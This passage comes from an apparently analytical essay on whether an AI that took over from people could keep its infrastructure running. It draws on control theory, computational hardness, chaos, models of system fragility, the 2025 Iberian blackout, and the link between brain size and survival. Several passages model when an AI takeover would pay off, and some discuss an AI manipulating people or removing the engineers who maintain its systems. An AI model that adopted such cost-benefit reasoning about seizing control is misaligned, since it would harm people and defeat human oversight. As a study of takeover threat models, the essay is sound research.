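To get the one good result every time, the controller needs twelve responses. It also has to identify which fault has occurred, because a controller that cannot distinguish the faults can do no better than one with a single response.

An intelligent controller could choose well among its three responses and might invent nine more, but it would need equipment to carry them out. For an AI working without people, that equipment would include robots and factories. Ashby's law therefore makes the distinction between capability and power more exact.

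The law applies only to disturbances that need different treatment, and an agent can often reduce their number. A roof protects a house from rain, hail and snow without anyone having to tell them apart.

In the 1940s, Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found a different limit, which applies to feedback controllers. A feedback controller measures an error and corrects it, as a person does when adjusting a shower. This works well if the water cools slowly. If the temperature swings quickly, each turn of the tap takes effect after the water has already begun to change back, and makes the next swing worse. Reacting more strongly controls the slow changes better but makes some of the fast ones worse.

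Let *S*(*f*) be the factor by which the controller multiplies a disturbance that repeats *f* times an hour. A value of 0.1 means that the controller reduces it to a tenth, and a value of 2 means that the controller doubles it. For a large class of stable systems, Bode's sensitivity integral says that

∫ ln *S*(*f*) d*f* = 0

over all frequencies from zero upwards. The logarithm is negative where the controller suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas have to balance. If the system would run out of control when left alone, like a broom balanced on a hand, the total is above zero and there must be more amplification than suppression.

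Suppose a controller suppresses all disturbances that repeat less often than once an hour, and its pumps and valves are too slow to affect anything above a certain frequency. The amplification then has to occur at frequencies between those two limits. The table shows how large the amplification is if the controller spreads it as evenly as possible across that range.

| Fastest disturbance the equipment can affect | Amplification if slow disturbances fall tenfold | Amplification if slow disturbances fall a hundredfold |
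|---|---|---|
| 2 per hour | 10 times | 100 times |
| 4 per hour | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 10 per hour | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |

Better software could move the amplification to frequencies where disturbances are rare, but could not reduce the total. Faster pumps and valves would help more, because they would let the controller spread the amplification over a wider range of frequencies, with less at each.

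Bode's result applies to linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, and to controllers that react only to errors they have already measured. An agent that saw a disturbance coming could prepare for it and do better than the result allows. This exception is important for a very intelligent agent, although chaos limits how far ahead it can see disturbances coming.

### Problems that take too long to solve

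Even an agent with perfect information may not have time to work out what to do. Suppose a lorry leaves a depot, makes 20 deliveries and returns. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 38 years to find the shortest. With 25 deliveries it would need nearly 250 million years.

The shortest route through a set of stops can be found without checking every possible route, but the problem is still NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also give quick methods for thousands of other difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. When the work doubles with each added item, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Better weather instruments similarly improve forecasts only a little.

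This limit seldom matters in practice because it concerns the worst cases. Real delivery routes have a structure that lets an algorithm rule out huge numbers of possibilities at once. In 2006, a team that included the mathematician William Cook found a route through 85,900 points in a computer-chip design and proved it was the shortest. Most agents would also accept a route 1% longer than the shortest. An AI planning its own repairs would need only a schedule that kept it running, not the best possible one.

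Cryptography is an exception, because cipher designers look for problems that are hard in almost every case. A good cipher could keep a very intelligent AI out of a system for as long as the underlying problem stayed hard. But nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and an AI may find a method that people missed. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that an internal Claude model had found for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer ciphers rely on similar problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break the current US standards, but the group expects the attack to improve.

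Other mathematical results from the same autumn show that a long record of human failure is weak evidence that something is impossible. In November, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old claim about how prime numbers are distributed. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which dates from 2002. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to far outperform people at only a few tasks, and mathematics now looks like one of them.

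The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. The AI that proved it helped to establish a limit that also applies to AIs, at least in the worst cases.

These successes are also weak evidence about forecasting, because a mathematical problem contains all the information needed to solve it and chance doesn't affect the answer. Someone may fail to prove a theorem only because they missed an idea, but predicting next month's storms may require information that no agent could get.

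### Steering instead of predicting

The best reply to all these limits is that an agent can often get what it wants without making the difficult prediction. Readers of Heninger and Johnson pointed out that people deal with the weather largely by preparing for whatever comes. An expert pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be after twenty bounces, but can keep it where the flippers can control it. A capable machine would likewise look for a plan that did not depend on predictions it could not make.

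The horizon formula shows why this works. Suppose that errors double every day, and that an agent measures the system once a day and corrects it to within *d*. The error grows from *d* to 2*d* between corrections, and each correction brings it back to *d*. As long as a suitable correction is available, the agent can keep the system on course for years, even if its prediction horizon is only ten days. But one reader noted that a chaotic system will stop doing what an agent wants soon after the agent loses contact with it.

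Chaos can make steering easier, because a small push grows into a large effect. In the early 1980s, NASA redirected an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet with the little fuel it had left, using the complicated combined gravity of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun. But the engineers had to account for only a few large bodies and could track the craft accurately. Errors in the atmosphere grow in a vast number of independent ways, so by Ashby's law an agent steering the weather would need a vast number of independent responses.

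A buffer usually costs less than better prediction. A data centre with a day's supply of fuel does not have to predict which storm will bring down the power line if engineers can repair it within a day. In the formula, the fuel raises *a*, the error that the agent can tolerate. Chaotic systems often stay within a certain range, and an agent that can tolerate the whole range does not need a forecast. For example, people do not need a temperature forecast to stay comfortable in a house designed for anything from −30 to 40 °C. However, buffers use up resources, have to be large enough for hazards that may never have occurred before, and do not guarantee that one failure won't set off others.

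Steering people is different because they respond. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over long periods. A reader objected that they underestimate how easily people already manipulate one another. A swindler can adjust the story to the victim's replies without having predicted them. Another reader replied that people with much less intelligence than a manipulator can undo its influence if they react faster, and that they could make some decisions unpredictable by basing them on random numbers.

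Limits on prediction matter most for plans that an agent cannot correct later. An AI that manipulates people gradually can learn from its mistakes, but one that attacks them and loses the engineers who maintain its power supply may not be able to try again.

The same limits imply that *q* can never reach zero. A nonzero *q* would not by itself deter an AI from taking over, because in the extended model a takeover can benefit the AI even when *q* is only a little below *p*, the chance that people will switch the AI off. None of these theorems shows that *q* must stay that high.

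Some unavoidable hazards, such as a huge solar storm, might also destroy the AI whether or not it stayed with people. Suppose that such hazards have a 1% chance of ending the AI in each step under either choice, with *p* at 1%, *g* at 0.99 and no other risk of breakdown. Cooperating is then worth 33.7 and taking over 49.3 − *C*, so the highest *C* at which the AI would take over falls from 48.75 to about 15.6. It falls because the AI has less future to protect. The AI would still take over if *C* were close to zero.

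## Whether complex and well-optimised systems become more fragile

To last longer without people, an AI would add spare parts, backup power, sensors, and software to manage them. Each addition would guard against some breakdown, but it could also break down itself or affect the rest of the system in unplanned ways. Ecologists, engineers and economists have studied whether systems become more fragile as they grow more complex.

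### What backups can do

Suppose a machine needs all of its 1,000 parts, and each part has a 99.9% chance of lasting the year. The chance that the whole machine lasts is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the designer installs a second copy of every part, a pair fails only when both copies do, which is a one-in-a-million chance, and the machine's chance of lasting the year rises to 99.9%.

Common-cause failures would spoil this result. Suppose that floods, faulty batches and other shared causes account for 5% of failures. The chance that a pair fails is then about

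0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

and the machine's chance of lasting the year falls to about 95%. The table shows what else the designer could try.

| Design | Chance that the machine lasts the year |
|---|---|
| One copy of each part | 37% |
| Two copies, no shared causes | 99.9% |
| Two copies, 5% of failures shared | 95.0% |
| Three copies, 5% of failures shared | 95.1% |
| Two copies, 0.5% of failures shared | 99.4% |
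| Two copies, 5% of failures shared, each part ten times more reliable | 99.5% |

A third copy adds almost nothing, because whatever destroys two copies together will usually destroy three. The designer gains much more from better parts, or from copies that have less in common. Intelligence therefore helps most in finding shared causes of failure, which can be hard to see. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* describes how carmakers had tried to protect their supply of components but discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down.

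Omohundro expects an AI to keep copies of itself in different places, but any flaw in its software would be in every copy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that human institutions could likewise fail together if they all relied on the same AI models.

### Whether size makes a system unstable

Ecologists once widely believed that a food web with more species would be more stable, because energy could take more routes through it. In 1972, Robert May used the mathematics of random matrices to argue the opposite. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, summarises the result. Suppose there are *n* species, any two of them interact with probability *C*, and *σ* measures how strong the interactions typically are. Left alone, each species would return to its usual numbers at a rate *d*. If the interactions are random, the whole system recovers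 from a small disturbance only if

*d* > *σ* × √(*nC*)

With *d* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 and *C* = 25%, the limit is 100 species. A system well below that size will almost certainly recover, and one well above it almost certainly will not.

By the same formula, a system could keep growing and remain stable if each species interacted with about 20 others however many there were, because *nC* would stay at about 20, within the limit. May also pointed out that dividing a system into blocks can make it more stable. In simulations of 12 species with 15% of the possible links, almost none of the systems were stable, but 35% were stable when the same number of links joined species only within three separate blocks of four.

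Real food webs are not random either. Wolves harm deer but deer benefit wolves, and such opposite effects tend to dampen disturbances. In 2012, Allesina and Tang added this to May's formula by multiplying the right-hand side by 1 + *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between two species' effects on each other. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the limit in the example from 100 species to 400.

Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, tested May's prediction on 116 food webs from around the world. They found no relationship between stability and the number of species, the share of possible links that exist or the variation in the links' strength. They then shuffled the data to remove particular features. Real webs have many weak interactions and a few strong ones, and when they replaced this pattern with a bell curve, more complex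 webs were less stable, as May had predicted. Removing the correlation between predators' and prey's effects on each other had a similar but weaker effect.

The webs had only 6 to 54 groups of species, and the test covered only small disturbances. *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability* notes that some studies have found more stability in richer webs and others have found less. Ecologists can also sample only the food webs that have survived. The results show that complex systems can be stable, but an engineer's new system has not been through the same selection.

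### Normal accidents and safe airlines

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents in engineered systems after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, failures can combine in ways that operators neither expect nor understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene.

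Perrow thought complexity and tight coupling were each manageable alone. A university is complex, but a problem in one department seldom disrupts the others. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how it can fail. In a system with both properties, operators need freedom to improvise because the failures are unfamiliar, but they also need strict central rules because there is no time to improvise.

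He also warned that safety devices add complexity. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, designers added metal plates as a late safety measure. In 1966 one came loose and blocked coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, challenged Perrow's pessimism. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. Staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes. They followed strict rules in normal times, but in an emergency the person who knew most could take charge, regardless of rank. These organisations seemed to meet both demands that Perrow thought incompatible.

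However, some organisations that researchers choose for their good records may merely have been lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and found a series of alarming close calls.

Commercial aviation provides better evidence against Perrow because it has so many flights to count. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and his colleague Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Flying became almost 40 times safer while airliners acquired far more electronics and software and air traffic grew much heavier. IATA, the airlines' association, reported seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024.

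Airlines achieved this partly by keeping slack that they could have cut, such as reserve fuel and wide gaps between aircraft. They also learned from failures, because investigators publish the causes of crashes and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of the same type. But in its hurry to keep up with a new Airbus, Boeing gave the 737 MAX a flight-control program that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft.

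An AI could run its factories as airlines run their fleets, and learn a great deal from small failures. Aviation could also learn from its worst accidents because the rest of the industry survived them, but an AI that suffered a breakdown beyond repair could not apply the lesson.

### Protection against expected hazards

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle studied what optimisation does to a system. In their model, a forester decides which plots to plant on a square grid. A single spark then lands somewhere and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The forester wants to have as many trees left as possible, on average.

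Planting trees densely at random is disastrous because they form one connected mass. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can plant densely and leave empty strips as firebreaks. In Carlson and Doyle's simulation, this kept more than 90% of the plots covered with unburnt trees on average.

The firebreaks take up land, so the forester puts most of them where sparks are common. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the best spacing. On a flat surface, the ideal area of a patch between firebreaks is proportional to

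(chance of a spark)^(−2/3)

Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patch is therefore 100 times larger. If the weather changes and sparks begin to land there, each fire will burn 100 times as much forest. A tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through to the next patch.

Carlson and Doyle called this highly optimised tolerance. The system copes well with the hazards its designer expected but badly with other hazards or small design flaws. They saw the same pattern in the internet, which easily survives the loss of a router but is very sensitive to software bugs. Bode's integral describes a similar trade-off for feedback controllers.

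Newman and colleagues replied that the forester does not have to accept the largest fires. Their cautious forester judges each result by (1 − *s*)^*α*/*α*, where *s* is the share of the forest that burns. At *α* = 1, this is the same as maximising the average harvest. When *α* is negative, losing everything counts as infinitely bad. In a simulated forest of 128 by 128 plots, the cautious forester eliminated the risk of total loss, and the average yield fell from the ordinary forester's 90.4% to 90.0% at *α* = −3 and 88.8% at *α* = −5.

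Preventing huge fires could reduce average output more in other models, as Newman and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect smaller patches to limit the damage from design flaws and unexpected sparks, although they did not test this. Still, their result suggests that an intelligent designer would build a system with this kind of fragility mainly by choice. A designer that cared only about average output this year might accept the risk of a huge fire, while one that wanted to keep its forest for centuries would have good reason to give up some output for more firebreaks.

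### Networks that depend on one another

Modern infrastructure ties systems together, whereas firebreaks work by separating things. Power stations, for example, need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two such networks, with each node depending on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

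If some power stations fail, the computers paired with them fail too. Other computers then lose their connection to the main computer network and stop working, which shuts down the power stations paired with them. This repeats until the failures stop spreading or nothing is left working.

A single random network whose nodes have four links each on average keeps a connected core until it has lost 75% of its nodes, and the core shrinks gradually. Two interdependent networks of this kind collapse after a random loss of only about 39%. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes still work after failures have cascaded between the networks, and just beyond it almost none do. Such a sudden collapse might give an operator none of the warning that a gradual decline would.

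The model is harsh because no node has a second partner or a backup battery. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin later found that collapse becomes gradual again if few enough nodes depend on the other network. A designer could therefore reduce the risk of sudden collapse by making each network less dependent on the other.

### Why firms stop near the cliff

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, found a similar cliff in supply chains, and also asked whether firms would keep away from it. Each firm in their model needs *m* specialised inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. A supply relationship works with probability *x*, and fails if, for example, a delivery is late or a factory burns down. If a fraction *r* of the suppliers can produce, the fraction of their customers that can produce is

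(1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)^*m*

The same formula then applies to the customers' customers, and so on. The table shows the results for firms that need two inputs and have two possible suppliers for each.

| Chance that a relationship works | Firms able to produce after 5 stages | After 10 stages | After 15 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| 80% | 74% | 42% | less than 0.1% |

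The cliff is at about 84.4%. Above it, at least 79% of firms can produce, however long the chain is, but below it, production in a long enough chain falls almost to zero. The cliff exists only if firms need at least two specialised inputs, as nearly all makers of complex goods do. An Airbus A380, for instance, has millions of parts from more than a thousand companies.

Firms can spend money to make their relationships more reliable. Elliott and colleagues proved that a planner for the whole economy would never leave it near the cliff, because spending a little more there would bring an enormous benefit. But each firm pays for its own precautions, while its customers get part of the benefit. A firm whose suppliers are already reliable can also save money by taking fewer precautions. As a result, over a range of costs and profits, firms' own choices leave the economy right at the edge of the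 cliff.

An economy in this position copes well with a fire at one factory, because other firms have backup suppliers. It collapses if something makes all supply relationships slightly less reliable, such as a credit squeeze or an epidemic. The model assumes that firms cannot strengthen these relationships once the shock has begun, so it describes short crises better than slow changes. If production is profitable enough compared with the cost of precautions, firms take enough of them to keep the economy safely away from the point where a slight loss of reliability causes collapse, even without a central planner.

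### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to Digital Substation, grid operators had calculated that morning that the system could survive the loss of any one component. A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, and presented its findings in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

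Earlier that day, operators had dampened swings in the power flow, but the measures they used also raised the voltage. It stayed within the permitted range, but Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines where Portugal allowed 420, which left little room below the level at which power stations disconnect to protect themselves. Many wind and solar plants could not respond to changes in voltage. Operators had equipment to lower the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand, and only 58% of its capacity was in use at 12:32.

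At 12:32:57, generators near Granada supplying 355 megawatts disconnected. Generators help hold the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more of them disconnected. Generators supplying another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts more a second later. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected as well.

Automatic defences then cut off customers to save the grid. This helps when there is too little generation, but the problem was excess voltage, which disconnecting customers can worsen because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages. The defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Portugal's transmission system was fully back in service just after midnight, and Spain's at 4 a.m., according to Power Peak Digest.

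The blackout fits several of the models. It spread too fast for anyone to intervene, as Perrow would expect, and a remedy for one problem contributed to another. As in Carlson and Doyle's forest model, the protection suited a different hazard, and Europe had never had a blackout of this kind.

Complexity was not the only cause. Some conventional power stations did less to control the voltage than the rules required, and faced no economic consequences under those rules. The panel also concluded that the necessary remedies already exist. A capable AI could have switched on the remaining equipment in seconds, and might have noticed the narrow safety margin months earlier. The rest of Europe's grid had no significant disturbance, but if every grid used the same AI, a mistake in its model of voltage could cause blackouts in many countries at once.

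### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim applies this kind of reasoning to civilisation as a whole. He starts from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Bostrom fears that one will be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim suggests that harmless technologies could also destroy a civilisation if enough of them accumulate. He argues that if technology keeps developing, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

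He compares an old family farm, which needed draught animals and a blacksmith, with a modern one that needs satellites, microchips and remote servers. The old farm could borrow a horse from a neighbour, but modern farms may all lose the same server on the same day. They can't easily return to the old methods because the equipment and the people who knew how to use it are gone.

Manheim expects firms to spend too little on preventing this. A firm can't lose more than it owns, even if its failure does far more damage to others, so it has no financial reason to protect them fully. Moderate precautions might even make matters worse, because preventing small failures would let people build larger and more closely connected systems before anything went badly wrong.

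He lists assumptions that the hypothesis depends on. New technology must keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system. Society must never become so rich that it can easily afford plenty of slack. Weaknesses must remain hard enough to find that some failures still come as a surprise.

Aviation is evidence against the hypothesis because it shows that an industry can grow more complex and much safer for decades. Manheim could answer that one well-regulated industry does not protect the others, and that his hypothesis requires only one critical system to become fragile enough to bring down the rest. He already accepts that computer networks are resilient because engineers designed them to be. His evidence shows that hidden dependencies are common, but not that the overall danger is growing.

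That matters because even a small constant danger makes collapse certain eventually. If civilisation had a 1% chance of collapsing in each decade, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 37%. If the danger instead started at 1% and shrank by a tenth every decade, the chance of never collapsing would be about 90%. Manheim's conclusion therefore depends on whether people, or AIs, can keep finding weaknesses faster than they create them.

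### Complexity or competition

Elliott and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of complexity from those of competition, because their planner and their firms face the same supply network. Complex production makes sudden collapse possible in both cases, but only the firms end up at the point where it would happen. Newman and colleagues' two foresters likewise manage the same forest and differ only in how much they fear losing it. Incentives largely determine how close a complex system comes to sudden collapse.

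A superintelligent designer with no rivals could keep some slack, as the planner does. This would remove much of the fragility that comes from competition, if the designer cared enough about its future. But the planner in the model knows exactly where the cliff is, while a real designer would have to find it. A machine with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three that might interact badly. A more intelligent designer could rule out most of these without testing them. It could also follow May's example and build the machine in separate blocks, so that fewer parts could affect one another.

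If complexity were the main cause of fragility, every AI would have a reason to keep its industry simple, whether or not it had rivals. If competition matters more, an AI's safety depends on its circumstances. Several AIs competing for resources might cut their safety margins, as firms do. A single AI might do the same if it expected people to switch it off soon, because it would have to build its own industry quickly.

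An AI that took over existing infrastructure would inherit systems that people had optimised under competition. Manheim points out that the people who run such systems compensate for some of their fragility by sharing information and making decisions on the spot. An AI that removed those people would have to compensate for that fragility itself, in systems whose weaknesses it might not yet have found.

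## Evidence from animals, people and societies

Models of forests, grids and supply chains explain how systems become fragile, but they do not compare more intelligent agents with less intelligent ones. Biologists and epidemiologists have made such comparisons, using brain size or test scores as a rough measure of intelligence and counting deaths or extinctions. Nearly all of this evidence is observational, so something other than intelligence could explain many of the results. People with high test scores, for example, tend to have more schooling and better jobs.

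### Brains as a buffer

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult human's body mass but uses nearly 20% of the body's energy. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains compensate for the energy they use by making behaviour more flexible. An animal that can find new food when its usual food runs out, or recognise an unfamiliar predator, should be less likely to die.

In *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (2007), Sol, Székely and colleagues studied 303 wild populations of 224 bird species. They compared each species' brain size, relative to what its body size would predict, with the share of adults that die each year. Their statistical model allowed for the tendency of related species, and of birds in the same region, to have similar death rates. Species with relatively large brains had lower mortality.

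Harvard University's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) reports that half of all spruce grouse die in an average year, compared with about 10% of cockatoos. At those rates, an adult grouse can expect to live about two more years and a cockatoo about ten. But cockatoos also breed more slowly than grouse, and their long lives may have made a large brain worth growing. *Long life evolves in large brained bird lineages* compared several possible causal paths in 339 species and found support for both a direct link from brain size to lifespan and an indirect one through slower breeding.

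Large brains also seem to help birds in unfamiliar places. In 2005, Sol and other colleagues examined more than 600 attempts to introduce birds to new regions and found that species with relatively large brains established themselves more often. The main confounder is that people chose which species to release and how many birds to send. Birding Wire describes a later study in which larger-brained birds were better at colonising seasonal, unpredictable habitats. The study also found that large brains had often evolved in stable habitats, so the ability to cope with change may have begun as a side effect.

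### Larger brains and extinction

A species can have long-lived adults and still die out. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, compared the brain sizes of 474 mammal species with their status on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's ranking of threatened species. They used path analysis, which tests whether the data fit a proposed diagram of causes, and accounted for shared ancestry among the species.

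Mammals with larger brains for their body size had longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Species with longer pregnancies and later weaning were more threatened. On the model's threat scale, the effects were 0.49 per logarithmic unit of gestation length and 0.51 per logarithmic unit of weaning age. Once the model included these traits, the direct effect of brain size was 0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.07 to 2.11, so it is unclear whether a larger brain helped or harmed a species in any other way. Among primates alone, larger brains were also directly linked to greater threat.

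The main confounder is human activity. The link between slow breeding and threat held among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. It did not appear among 40 species that face habitat loss without hunting, but only 11 of those were threatened, too few to tell whether the link is absent there.

Part of the link may also come from the Red List's rules. One rule measures a species' decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. A population that shrinks by 1.5% a year loses 14% in ten years, too little to count as threatened under this rule. If its generations last 20 years, the same rate of decline adds up to 60% over three generations, and the species counts as endangered.

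The record of past extinctions is more favourable to large brains. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) covers the period from about 115,000 to 500 years ago, when many of the largest land mammals died out. It estimates brain size from skull cavity volume in 50 extinct and 291 living species. At the same body size, the living species had brains 83% larger.

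Much of this gap reflects which groups of animals died out. The gap fell to 53% when Dembitzer and colleagues allowed for differences between orders, such as carnivores and primates, and to 14% when they allowed for the whole family tree. Many of the small-brained species lived in South America and Australia, which lost the most large mammals and where animals had never met human hunters. Body size also predicted extinction much better than brain size did. A model with body mass alone accounted for 81% of the variation in which species survived, and adding brain size raised this to 84%.

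The ecologist Eric Abelson has linked larger brains to both higher and lower extinction risk. Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* describes his study of several hundred living mammals, in which species with relatively large brains were more likely to be endangered, especially smaller-bodied ones. He later studied carnivores from the past 40 million years. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, a doubling of brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction for most species, but made little difference for the largest tenth. Abelson thinks humans have completely changed what drives species extinct.

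### How both findings can hold

A simple calculation shows how a large brain could protect individuals but endanger the species. The average number of daughters that a newborn female will have is roughly

chance of surviving to breed × daughters per year / yearly death rate of adults

The population holds steady if the result is 1 and shrinks if it is lower. The table compares two invented species before and after hunters start killing an extra 10% of adults each year.

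| Species | Chance of surviving to breed | Daughters per year | Adult death rate | Lifetime daughters | Lifetime daughters with hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small brain, fast breeding | 20% | 2 | 40% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Large brain, slow breeding | 50% | 0.2 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Adults of the large-brained species are a quarter as likely to die in an ordinary year as adults of the other, faster-breeding species, so hunting raises their death rate proportionally more. If hunters kill an extra 10% of adults each year, the death rate doubles for the large-brained species but rises by only a quarter for the others. To limit their own rise to a quarter, the large-brained species would have to avoid three-quarters of the hunting deaths. They might avoid that large a share of the deaths caused by a few people with spears or a slowly changing climate, but not of those caused by guns and bulldozers.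 If so, a large brain could have helped during the Ice Age and be a burden now.

Real primates fit this picture fairly well. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) expresses differences between species in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the species vary. In earlier comparisons, species with a relative brain size one standard deviation larger first bred 0.6 standard deviations later on average, with birth rates 0.5 lower and maximum lifespans only 0.2 longer. On those figures, large-brained primates should hardly be able to sustain their numbers.

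Song and van Schaik found the missing survival benefit among the young. Across 18 wild species, females' survival to breeding age was 0.77 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in relative brain size. They think this is because large-brained parents protect and feed their young for longer. The sample is small, and growing and breeding slowly might improve the survival of mothers and young regardless of brain size. Even with this benefit, populations of the largest-brained primates cannot recover quickly from losses.

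Experiments on guppies show a similar trade-off without most of these confounders, because the researchers bred the fish for brain size. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, large-brained females survived 13.5% longer than small-brained ones among predators, while brain size made no difference to males' survival. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the large-brained guppies had 19% fewer young.

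Birds may avoid part of the burden because the mother often has help feeding the chicks, usually from the father. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest this is why large brains do not seem to raise birds' extinction risk. Birds do not avoid all of it, since *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* finds that larger-brained parrots live longer and notes that long-lived species are more often threatened.

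One species' intelligence can also be a hazard to others. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues examined fossils from the past four million years in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (2020). Large carnivores died out faster as the brains of human ancestors grew. The extinctions also tracked changes in vegetation, and a correlation between two long trends is weak evidence of cause. Still, early humans could have harmed the carnivores by stealing their kills.

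### Test scores and death rates

Intelligence tests allow a more direct comparison between people within one country, who share many of the same hazards. On 4 June 1947, teachers in Scotland gave a 45-minute reasoning test to almost every child born in 1936. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) traced 65,765 of them up to age 79, by which time 25,979 had died. The table gives the difference in death rate for each 15 points of childhood test score, after allowing for age and sex.

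| Cause of death | Difference per 15 extra points |
|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | −28% |
| Coronary heart disease | −25% |
| Stroke | −24% |
| Injury | −19% |
| Smoking-related cancers | −18% |
| Dementia | −16% |
| Other cancers | −4% |

*Childhood IQ and survival to 79* (Čukić, Brett and colleagues, 2017) puts the difference in mortality from all causes at 20%. Mortality fell steadily as scores rose across the whole range, so poor health among the lowest scorers does not alone explain the pattern.

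Family background is the most obvious confounder. In a representative group of about 4,000 children studied by Calvin and colleagues, the father's job, overcrowding at home and school absences explained no more than about a quarter of the association. In a separate Scottish sample, smoking and social position in adulthood accounted for between 16% and 58% of it, depending on the cause of death. Intelligence could act partly through these two factors, since people with higher scores are less likely to smoke and more likely to quit.

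The difference between smoking-related and other cancers suggests that behaviour matters a great deal. But some of the association between intelligence and longer life may have nothing to do with good decisions, because a generally well-functioning body might produce both. *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* reports that simple reaction speed predicts death about as well as test scores do, even though reacting quickly does not help people make better decisions about smoking. Twin studies also suggest that many of the same genes affect intelligence and lifespan.

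Calvin and colleagues also mention the opposite pattern for skin cancer, which was more common in men with higher scores among more than a million Swedish conscripts. The Scottish data showed a similar pattern that was too weak to be conclusive, perhaps because these Scots had grown up before cheap flights to hot countries. Being able to afford holidays in the sun may have raised the risk of skin cancer, but the increase was small compared with the reduction in heart and lung disease.

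### Taking risks and being at risk

*On the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Risk Preference*, a review by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues (2018), found that people with higher cognitive ability tend to avoid harmful risks but are often more willing to take favourable ones.

In an earlier experiment by the same economists, about 1,000 German adults each made up to 20 choices between a sure payment and a coin toss for €300 or nothing. The sure payment began at €0 and rose in steps of €10 to €190. The toss is worth €150 on average, so it was a favourable risk whenever the sure payment was smaller than that. People who did better on two short cognitive tests were more willing to take the toss.

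Someone who turns down a certain €120 for the toss gains €30 on average and at worst gets nothing. Smoking gives modest pleasure but greatly shortens life expectancy. A person who weighs the odds carefully would take the toss and refuse the cigarettes. A low death rate is therefore evidence that people avoid bad gambles, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat good ones.

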